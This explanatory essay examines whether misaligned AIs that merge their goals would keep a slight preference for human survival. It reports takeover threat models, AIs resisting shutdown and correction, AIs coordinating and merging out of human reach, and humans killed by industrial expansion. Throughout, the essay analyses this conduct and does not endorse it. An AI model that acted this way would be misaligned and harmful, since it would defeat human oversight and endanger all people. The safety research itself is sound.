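# Whether a slight preference for humans would survive when AI systems merge their goals

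## The question and the ideas it rests on

A value handshake is a proposed deal between AI systems with different goals. Instead of fighting for control of the future, the systems merge into one successor that pursues a mix of their goals. The idea dates from the late 2000s. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that can cooperate by trading or by merging. The idea interests researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI from doing great harm, because humans might have no part in the negotiation. If the AIs were stronger than all human institutions combined, human survival could depend on whether any of them cared about people, even slightly, and whether that concern survived the merger.

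Suppose two AI systems, A and B, together control all the factories, weapons and computers that matter. A holds 90% of this power and is indifferent to humans. B holds 10%. B's main goals don't involve humans either, but it slightly prefers that they stay alive and would give up a tiny share of resources for that. The two systems can fight or merge their goals.

If A and B fight and strength decides the result, A wins nine times out of ten. Humans then die, even though A has nothing against them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the likely cause as industrial expansion, in which AIs with all the power and no motive to spare anyone would boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. If B wins, it spares the humans. War therefore leaves humanity about a one in ten chance of survival, before counting the people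 the fighting would kill.

If A and B merge, the successor gives A's goals nine tenths of the weight and B's goals one tenth. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, which Redwood Research estimates would lose them well under one billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. Suppose the loss is one billionth, and B would give up as much as one millionth for this. At one tenth of the weight, B's preference still justifies giving up one ten-millionth, about a hundred times the loss, so the successor keeps humans alive. On these numbers, humans do far better in the merger than in the war. Whether that is true in general depends on exactly what B wants and how the bargaining goes. The arguments on both sides use terms from decision theory and economics.

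### Goals, gambles and bargains

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers and people in general want. For example, a system trained to run a company's warehouses might come to value the number of parcels moved as an end in itself, so much that it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Both A and B are misaligned in this sense. B wants humans to survive, but it is still misaligned because it has taken power that nobody meant it to have.

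People disagree about how often a misaligned AI would resemble B. Redwood Research guesses that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive in perhaps 85% of cases, either because they cared a little about humans or because another powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. One reader replying to the post put the figure at 10 to 15% at most.

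Researchers describe how much an AI cares about something with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher expected number. Someone might assign 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. *Utility function*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that the numbers record how large one step is compared with another. Here the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as big as the step from nothing to vanilla. The numbers don't measure pleasure, and doubling all three or adding 5 to each would leave the person's choices unchanged.

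When an agent cannot be sure what will happen, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it means a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 8 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

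So B's choices depend on how strongly it prefers a world with humans to one without them, and not only on which it ranks higher. An AI with a slight preference for humans wants them to fare well but would make only a tiny sacrifice for it. Suppose B assigns a value of 1 to having all the resources for its own project, and human survival adds one millionth to that. B can choose a plan that is certain to win but kills everyone, or a plan that spares humans but might fail and leave B with nothing. It will choose the second plan only if the added risk of failure is below about one in a million. This is why Redwood Research expects slight preferences to protect people from industrial expansion but hardly at all from an AI that finds mass killing useful for winning.

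The remaining terms concern deals between two parties. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two human movements racing to control the first AI with general human-level abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each movement has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so it can expect 50 from the race. This pair of values, 50 and 50, is the disagreement point, which is what the parties can expect if they don't reach a deal.

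Tomasik then supposes that the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects. The ecologists may find this about 60% as good as complete victory, in which case both movements get 60 for certain. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Racing is not Pareto optimal here, because the deal gives both movements more. The deal is Pareto optimal if every change that would lift one movement above 60 would push the other below 60.

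Applied to A and B, this idea gives the basic argument for hope. Under any agreement where humans die and B has some resources for its own project, B could instead give up one billionth of everything to keep humans alive, which it values at one millionth. A's share would not change, so the original agreement is not Pareto optimal, and two competent negotiators should not settle for it. The argument fails if A wants humans dead or wants the particular planet they live on. It also doesn't count humans' own interests, because they are not a party to the deal. If neither negotiator cared about humans, an outcome in which they all died could be Pareto optimal.

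Many Pareto optimal deals are usually possible, some better for A and some better for B. A party's bargaining weight is how much its goals count in the compromise. In the opening case the weights are 90% and 10%, because people who discuss such mergers usually assume that a party's weight matches its power. Tomasik defends this assumption by arguing that a party will not accept much less than it could expect to win by fighting. He concedes that this has little to do with fairness.

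A weight of 10% means nothing, however, until the parties agree on a scale. If B multiplied all its utilities by a thousand, its own choices wouldn't change, but its goals would dominate if the successor simply added A's numbers to B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general problem: if utility measures only what an individual prefers, there is no clear sense in which Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10. Tomasik gets around the problem by setting victory at 100 and defeat at 0 for everyone. On that scale, B's wish for human survival is worth one ten-thousandth of a point.

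Suppose that keeping humans alive takes a share c of all the resources the AIs will ever control. Let h be the largest share of those resources that a given AI would give up to keep humans alive. In the opening case, c is one billionth and B's h is one millionth. An AI with no rivals keeps humans alive if its h is larger than c.

With fixed caring, an AI's h stays the same however rich it is. With proportional caring, h is a constant fraction f of whatever the AI owns. Suppose f is one millionth. If B gets a tenth of all resources in the merger, its h is one ten-millionth, which is still a hundred times c, the share of all resources that human survival requires. But if it gets only one part in ten thousand, its h falls to one ten-billionth, a tenth of c.

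### How the preference could fail

Even if B has the preference, it can fail to benefit humans in four ways: it is too weak, it is for the wrong thing, B bargains it away, or B is destroyed before acting on it.

A preference is too weak when h is smaller than c, and c may not always be tiny. Redwood Research points to AIs in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down. Any one of them that spared humans might then lose a substantial part of its final share, because the others would not wait. To an impatient AI, a month's delay could also matter far more than one part in a million. An AI might also never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very minor aims that take very few resources and have no connection with their main work. Redwood Research thinks AIs would probably do better, but does not rule this failure out.

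Even a strong preference might not help humans if it is for the wrong thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods, make this argument in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of the universe so that free people can get what they want. It might grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve humans but alter them to suit its other tastes, as a conservationist might preserve nature but remove the parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how wide the range of outcomes is, and do not predict any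 of them.

B could also trade the preference for something it wants more. Suppose A now has a use for the Earth in particular, and would lose five millionths of everything by letting humans stay there. A can offer B two millionths to drop the matter. B values human survival at only one millionth, so it accepts, and both AIs are better off. With the original numbers, A has no reason to make this offer, but it might still notice that B cares about the humans and threaten them to extract a concession.

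The last danger is that A destroys B in a war, and the world's only preference for humans disappears with B. A larger h would help only if it changed who won or whether they fought.

A separate worry is that the successor might not keep a promise to humans once it no longer needs them. Suppose people still run the power stations during the merger, and the AIs promise them a protected territory in return for keeping the electricity on. Ten years later, the successor has its own power stations, and the humans can no longer punish it for breaking the promise. If B's wish became one of the successor's goals, the successor protects the territory because it wants to. If the humans have only the promise, they depend on the successor having some other reason to keep it.

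### What exists today

The argument concerns possible future systems. No AI systems have merged in this way, and none controls resources on the scale of A or B. The argument's terms may also not fit today's language models, which may have no explicit utility function (a component that stores a value for every outcome and that another system could copy into a successor).

An agent can behave as if it had a utility function without containing one, so researchers have looked at what models choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and fitted a utility ranking to the answers. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if their essay or translation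 won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The models chose consistently between outcomes but did not work harder to bring about the ones they favoured.

This consistency has limits. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. Making a statement more attractive should never make a model choose it less often. Across 16 model set-ups, the models met this standard through all seven versions in 59.5% of cases on average. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, met it in 80.1%. The models understood which versions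 were more attractive, since they put the seven in the right order about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. With reasoning on, they were most consistent about life and species, at 89%, although consistency on a subject does not show how much weight a model gives it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models respond to the economic content of a choice like textbook rational agents, though irrelevant details of how the choice is presented can still sway them. The paper also reports training an open-source model to follow a chosen utility function, then recovering that function from the model's decisions on menus it had never seen. A neural network can therefore act on a definite utility function, at least in a narrow domain.

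A contributor to the online forum LessWrong objected, in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, that AIs without explicit utility functions would be not much better able to merge their goals than humans are. Dai replied that he expects AIs that improve themselves to end up with a utility function, or some other stable statement of their values, because it would make them harder to manipulate and make cooperation easier. He added that AIs without one could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise between their own. The closest human equivalent he could suggest was having and raising children together.

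## How AI systems might merge instead of fighting

Dai compared AIs with companies that merge. Two separate companies that trade have to bargain over each deal and make sure the other side keeps it, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes most of these problems but creates a new expense, because managers and staff have their own aims and the owners must pay to keep them in line for as long as the company exists. Dai argued that AIs could avoid this expense too, because their successor would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and have no other aims. They would need to check it only once, while building it. He expected this to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

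The blogger Scott Alexander called this deal a "values handshake" in "The Hour I First Believed", a half-joking essay about God that he published on April Fools' Day 2018. In his example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. The two AIs meet, and both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Even the paperclip AI has reasons not to fight. It might lose, it would have to spend resources on weapons, and winning could leave it too weak to resist someone else. The losing AI might also wreck the universe in desperation. So both rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. These numbers are the weights it gives the two goals, and it need not divide its material in the same ratio.

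The economist Robin Hanson compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect the law. If the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, humans could live comfortably on their savings. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Humans could then no longer rely on laws that the AIs kept for their own sake, and human survival would depend much more on the merged AI's goals.

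### The procedure

In later online discussions, Dai and others worked out how two AIs that distrust each other might carry out a merger.

A and B, the two AIs from the opening example, first exchange proposals until both accept a program for the successor, including the weight it gives to each side's goals. Either might lie about what it wants. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011), a study of formal rules for combining a group's goals, gives the example of Marie, who can change the outcome by misstating which holidays she would enjoy. Either AI might also try to get a larger weight by claiming to have a secret weapon. If A made this claim, B could promise it more weight if an agreed test confirmed that the weapon exists, but A might lose part of its advantage just by mentioning the weapon.

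Next, they build the successor where both can watch. A can check the program that goes into it, so A doesn't have to trust a copy of B's program, which B could have faked.

They then hand over their factories, weapons and computers to the successor a little at a time. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and in each one A gives the successor 0.9% of the world's resources and B gives 0.1%. After 50 rounds A has 45%, B has 5% and the successor has half. If B stops, A has made at most one more transfer than B. A and B can also program the successor to act exactly as A would if B fails to hand over its share, and as B would if A fails. Whatever A has already transferred would then keep working for A's goals, so A risks little by going first. This safeguard matters most for things that the AIs cannot hand over in parts, such as the access code to a weapon.

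Finally, A and B shut down. Sceptics point out that one of them might only pretend to shut down, or might have hidden weapons before the transfer began. The usual answer is that superhuman AIs would find a more secure process than people could design, which is plausible but leaves the details open.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why honest transfers can be stable. In the standard game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose each player can first send a program to a reliable builder and let the resulting machine play on its behalf. Both send the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed over their moves and cheats otherwise. A player who keeps its own move then faces a machine that cheats, so it gains nothing by holding back. With suitable programs, players can enforce any agreement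 that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone.

### Trade, treaties and surrender

If A and B only trade, they exchange particular things but remain separate AIs with their own goals and property. Under a treaty, they also stay separate but accept limits such as a border. A reader of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario about rival AIs, sketched such an arrangement, in which a separate AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty and property rights with robot police while the rivals keep building their own chip factories. If B surrenders, it gives up its resources, and only A's goals guide what happens next, except for any promises A chooses to keep.

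Merging, rather than drawing a border, would let Alexander's AIs use each resource where it is most productive. Suppose one region of space could yield 10 units of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and another could yield 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of both regions, it makes 5 + 2 = 7 units of its favourite product. A single successor that controls both regions can make 10 of each. A border between the regions would work as well here, but useful materials are rarely separated this cleanly, and the two AIs would have to keep trading as they discovered more of them. The successor would also meet any outside threat with all its forces, and it would have no neighbouring AI to guard against.

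The larger difference is enforcement. Suppose A would win a war against B nine times out of ten, and they agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with A getting everything on nine faces and B getting everything on the tenth. This keeps the odds of the war without the destruction. But if nothing binds A, it can attack after losing the roll, which cuts B's chance of ending up in control from 10% to 1%. If B instead surrendered in return for compensation, A could later take the compensation back. A merger protects B because B's goals are part of the only AI left with any power.

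A treaty would have one advantage for humans, which is that B would keep its own goals, so no compromise would weaken its wish that people survive. But B could act on that wish only in its own territory. If the Earth were in A's territory, B would have to buy the planet or persuade A to leave people alone. The successor in a merger would apply the wish everywhere, though with only a tenth of the weight.

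### Objections to the idea

Dai himself found two problems with his original proposal. Less than two months after making it, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same utility function for staples. A successor that adds the two functions together can satisfy only one of them, so it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the harder goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a successor that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer a toss to choosing the likelier goal. The two AIs can avoid this problem by tossing the coin themselves before they fix the successor's weights.

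Dai's other example involves beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different ones. Alone, each would make an attempt, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45%. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so the successor would try neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to create it.

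*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that a Pareto optimal successor to parties with different beliefs will generally shift weight towards the party whose predictions turn out better. In effect, the successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what happened. Suppose A gave an event a probability of 80%, B gave it 20%, and it happens. A's weight of 0.9 becomes 0.72 and B's weight of 0.1 becomes 0.02, so B's share drops from 10% to 2.7%. With the numbers in the opening example, B's wish would still justify using about 27 times what human survival requires, but a long run of bad predictions could eliminate that margin.

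These repairs assume that the AIs can identify their goals precisely enough to combine them. A neural network's goals might be so entangled with the rest of its thinking that nobody could extract them. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. One reply is that an AI wouldn't need to write its goals down as a formula. Each AI could find the parts of its network that evaluate outcomes, and the successor could maximise a weighted average of the two AIs' evaluations. If only some AIs could do this, they might outcompete the rest by merging.

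That reply is only partly reassuring for humans, because the AIs best at merging might be the ones least likely to have B's preference. In the same discussion, Dai suggested that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would find merging easier. A wish for humans to fare well is harder to specify than a wish for paperclips, because the successor needs definitions of "human" and "faring well".

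Another way around the problem is to combine the AIs' behaviour instead of their goals, which avoids having to extract a utility function. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a weighted mixture of agents and proves that its expected reward in any given environment is the weighted average of the agents' separate expected rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. If A would score 0 running the world alone and B would score 1, a mixture of 90% A and 10% B scores 0.1. Humans would then have a one in ten chance of survival, the same as in a war if we ignore the damage from the fighting. The much better odds in the opening example depend on combining goals, because the successor can then take into account that sparing humans barely interferes with what A wants.

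Two AIs might also be unable to build a successor that reliably has the goals they agreed on. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has an American and a Chinese AI build a joint successor with a mixture of their values. *AI 2027 response*, a critique of the scenario, accepts that the AIs might have an incentive to make this deal but doubts that they could enforce it and carry it out. It also questions whether an AI would be eager to create its own replacement, and estimates a 58% chance that sabotage would delay the work by at least three months if the AI did not trust the replacement's goals. Watching the construction would help one AI catch the other cheating, but it would not help if neither knew how to give a new mind exact goals. Dai's proposal requires AIs that have solved this problem, which human developers have not.

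Some AIs may also have to refuse to merge. Many safety researchers want AI systems to remain correctable, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that such an AI apparently could not merge with one that resists correction, or that answers to different people, because the successor could not satisfy both requirements. Two AIs controlled by the same people might still be able to merge if those people also controlled the successor. A and B no longer face this obstacle, since neither accepts human correction. Dai worried that correctable AIs would lose out to rivals that could merge freely, which would leave the future to systems like A and B.

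The broadest disagreement is about how soon AIs could cooperate this well. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about such minds' code. Hanson, in a passage quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system. Others expect AIs' ability to coordinate to improve gradually. They think humans will hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, and will have had time to notice the trend and respond.

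Current systems have some of the simpler skills involved in merging. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even when the researchers had replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. When models then wrote programs that could read their opponent's code from the previous round, those told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that programs cooperate more when they know more about each other.

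Cooperation is less dependable without outside help. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models from six families in four games that tempt players to cheat. All of them cheated when nothing supported cooperation, according to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Binding contracts and mediators that players could allow to act for them helped most. Letting a mediator choose one's move loosely resembles handing everything to a successor, but the players keep their goals and can play differently next time. Existing theoretical frameworks also don't describe merging agents very well, according to Richard Ngo, who supervises research on intelligent agency.

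Even if progress were slow, AIs could eventually learn to merge, but the slower pace could change who holds power when they do. If humans still controlled the factories and power stations, A and B would need them to consent or at least not interfere, so humans could demand a place in the agreement.

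## How strong a slight preference for humans has to be

In the opening example, B's wish survived the merger because the most B would give up for humans (h, one millionth) was far larger than what it would take to keep them alive (c, one billionth). The main participants in the debate mostly agree that c is tiny but disagree about whether h would be larger than c.

### What human survival would cost

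In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one trillionth and one billionth. For comparison, one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. In the Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt compared three ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of all resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running copies of their minds on computers would take the least, perhaps one trillionth, although many people would regard that as death.

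The energy and material that humans use make up hardly any of what AIs would give up by sparing them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors but leave a gap for Earth's daylight. They would lose slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's output through the gap. If the AIs expanded to other galaxies, even the whole Sun would be a trivial part of what they owned.

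An AI would lose much more by delaying its expansion than by leaving humans the Sun. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out later will reach fewer of them. Suppose the reachable universe contains a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and shrinks by one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would then lose more than a billion stars, compared with one star for leaving humans the Sun. But that is only one part in 60 billion of the total, and even a three-year delay would lose less than one billionth.

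Keeping humans alive would delay an AI because the fastest way to build up industry would make the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks an AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters quickly, then pause, probably for less than a month, to move everyone into them. To save the planet as well, the AI would have to build more in space, which he thinks would add less than three years. One reader was less sure, because an AI that could not take the Earth apart might have to start with the Moon and then Mercury, where some delays would be harder to avoid. Another pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have much more to rescue than eight billion humans.

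Soares argues that sparing humans would also be risky for an AI, because people who have built one superintelligent AI might build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them all. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce this danger to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. His answer applies to AIs that have already won control, not to a weaker one still fighting for it.

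### How much AIs would care

If c is one billionth, an AI with no rivals needs an h only slightly above one billionth. Christiano thinks many AIs would pass this test. He argues in terms of kindness, meaning a desire for weak creatures to get what they want, whichever ones happen to exist. He measures kindness by the share of its resources that a mind would devote to this.

He begins with humans, the only minds of this kind observed so far. People kill cows when they benefit from it, but he believes humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. This claim can be compared with what people do for animals. If the one known example spends more than a millionth, he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will spend less than a trillionth.

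Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, even if the species was not kind itself. Human kindness therefore still counts as evidence. He is replying to the objection that people ask about kindness only because they happen to have it, as a species that loved art might ask whether its machines would love art too.

Christiano then argues that a mind with many mixed drives has many chances to be kind. Suppose each drive has a one in a thousand chance of being kind. A mind with a single drive would almost certainly be unkind, but a mind with a thousand independent drives would have a 63% chance of containing at least one kind drive. With five thousand, the chance would be above 99%. These figures depend heavily on the drives being independent. If one feature of training made all the drives unkind together, five thousand of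 them would give no better odds than one.

Competition would also do little to remove such slight kindness. An AI that gave away one millionth of its resources in each of a thousand rounds of growth would finish with 99.9% as much as an otherwise identical rival that gave away nothing. For the same reason, competition would not produce kindness where training had left none. Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on accidents of how minds form, and that nobody understands these well enough to be confident. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little about the civilisation that created it, but he thinks 10% is too low.

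Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on accidents that AI training will not repeat. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that early humans used their own brains as models to predict what others would do, which worked because human brains are built in much the same way. But people also came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why they wince when they see someone drop a rock on his own toe. In an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explained that evolution got from there to sympathy because the machinery already existed and only a small change was needed. An AI does not begin with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people from the outside. It could become very good at this without sharing what they feel.

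Yudkowsky and Soares think other accidents mattered as well. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that goodwill spread beyond close family because early humans lived in small groups, were limited in how well they could deceive each other, and could not keep exact track of who was related to whom. A species that was better at arithmetic might have evolved to help relatives in exact proportion to their shared genes and to feel nothing for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they expect such concern to be much less likely in AIs than in aliens. Soares adds in *Niceness is unnatural* that a mind could do everything kindness did for early humans without being kind.

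Christiano does not think a list of accidents shows that kindness is rare. Ten unrelated features of human history may each have made people a little kinder, but other minds would have their own histories, and some accidents in those would also make them kinder. AIs, for example, learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. He sees no reason to think that human history was unusually favourable to kindness.

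The two sides also disagree about whether these influences would last. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that picking up a little concern for every idea one encounters may be a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if a young AI acquired a small wish for people to get what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that it would lose the wish once it began to reflect on its goals and modify itself.

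Christiano finds one difference between humans and AIs more persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter. A clever AI might notice every situation in which kindness was a disadvantage, and further training could then remove its kindness. But this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's scores in training.

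Humans are a single example, so they cannot show how often intelligent minds are kind. The evolutionary story explains how humans could have become kind by accident, but not how common such accidents are. Christiano's argument does not establish how common kindness is either, because nobody knows how many independent drives an AI would have or how likely each is to be kind. This uncertainty supports his doubts about extreme confidence more than it supports any particular number.

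Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject answers a narrower claim, that AIs would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Half a billionth of the Sun's output is the same share as $77 out of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but that does not mean he will.

Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the amount in the example. One said that humans would only be asking to keep something they already had, and that Arnault might grant such a request more readily than one for cash. Another replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame cathedral, and has no reason to choose any particular stranger. If he gave $77 to everyone who asked, he would run out of money after about 2.2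 billion requests.

The comparison refutes the claim that humans will survive simply because keeping them alive takes little. If h is zero, humans die however small c is. But the comparison gives no reason to think that h will be zero, and Christiano disputes that it will be. Knowing that an AI is generous in general doesn't help either if humans are only one of billions of things it could be generous to.

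### Fixed and proportional caring

Even an AI that definitely prefers humans to survive might never give up anything for them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 each and apples at 5 cents. If the two cost the same, the shopper will buy only peaches, not 1% apples, unless they get tired of peaches or like variety for its own sake. An AI could likewise value preserving Earth and still find a better use for every galaxy it might give up to do so.

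Greenblatt replied that he had meant an AI that would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after discovering how enormous those resources were. The disagreement is therefore about whether the amount an AI would give up is fixed or grows in proportion to its wealth.

Another reader of the Redwood Research notes illustrated fixed caring with an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own goals. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. If it owned 80 million stars, that would be a tenth of them and would look very generous, but it would still give up only eight million if it owned a billion galaxies.

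The table compares this AI with one whose caring is proportional, meaning that it would give up as much as one millionth of whatever it owns to save humans. The table assumes that saving them takes one billionth of everything, or 100 billion stars, and that the AI has to provide all of it.

| What the AI owns | Most it would give up with fixed caring | Most it would give up with proportional caring |
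|---|---|---|
| 100,000 galaxies | 8 million stars | 10 billion stars |
| 10 million galaxies | 8 million stars | 1 trillion stars |
| 1 billion galaxies | 8 million stars | 100 trillion stars |

The AI with fixed caring lets humans die in every row, because its h is 12,500 times smaller than c and doesn't grow as the AI gains resources. The AI with proportional caring also lets them die when it owns 100,000 galaxies, because it would be willing to give up only a tenth of the resources needed to save them. With ten million galaxies, it would be willing to give up ten times what is needed, and with a billion galaxies, a thousand times.

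Fixed caring can also be safer than proportional caring if the fixed amount is large enough. An AI that would always give up ten galaxies for humans would save them even if it owned only 100,000 galaxies, but the AI with proportional caring would not.

The case for expecting a very small fixed amount is strongest if the AI just adds up what it can do with each piece of matter. One reader considered an AI that wanted as much computation as possible, and assumed that a person needs about eight tonnes of material to live in minimal comfort. The reader roughly estimated that using this material to keep one person alive for one second would mean giving up as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. Such an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but it would never face that choice, because keeping humans alive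 always uses some matter.

The reader who gave the fruit example thought that an AI would spend a steady share of its resources on humans only if it had something like scope insensitivity, the human tendency to respond to a huge quantity much as to a small one. This reader expected a superintelligence not to have this tendency, because the tendency would interfere with many of its abilities. Greenblatt answered that most people don't care only about how matter is finally arranged, and advanced AIs may not either. Even people who lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much total wellbeing as possible, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

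Someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy may have a different kind of motive. They may simply object to killing people who already exist and want to live, whether or not they think humans are the best possible use of the matter they occupy. An AI with a similar objection could give up so much to spare humans that the choice would look absurd if it were only deciding what to fill the universe with.

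### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt also estimated probabilities for the outcomes, all assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. His figures are guesses, since he described the Redwood Research notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He starts with his 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then allows about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and works. He names three main ways a small motive could fail.

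The AI might be impatient. If waiting a year made its goals 1% less valuable to it, a month's delay would lose more than 800 times as much value as a preference worth one millionth could justify. An AI with that preference would accept a month's delay only if waiting a year lost less than about 0.0012% of the value. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, since the reward might have lost much of its value to them by the time they won, and that they would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

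Several AIs might also be racing each other and unable to agree on a pause. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month, and the final division of resources depends on which is ahead. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its rival grows to twice its size, and its share falls from a half to a third. It loses one sixth of everything, over 100 million times the one billionth in the opening example. If both pause together, their shares stay the same, and the only loss is from the delay itself. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead could matter enormously to one side even though it would add almost nothing to the total resources.

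Lastly, an AI might err by never getting round to saving humans. One reader suggested that this is more likely when saving them takes many steps. Suppose an AI would choose to preserve the Earth 10% of the time if it had to decide only once. If the plan had five steps and the AI decided afresh at each one, with the same 10% chance, it would complete the plan about once in 100,000 attempts.

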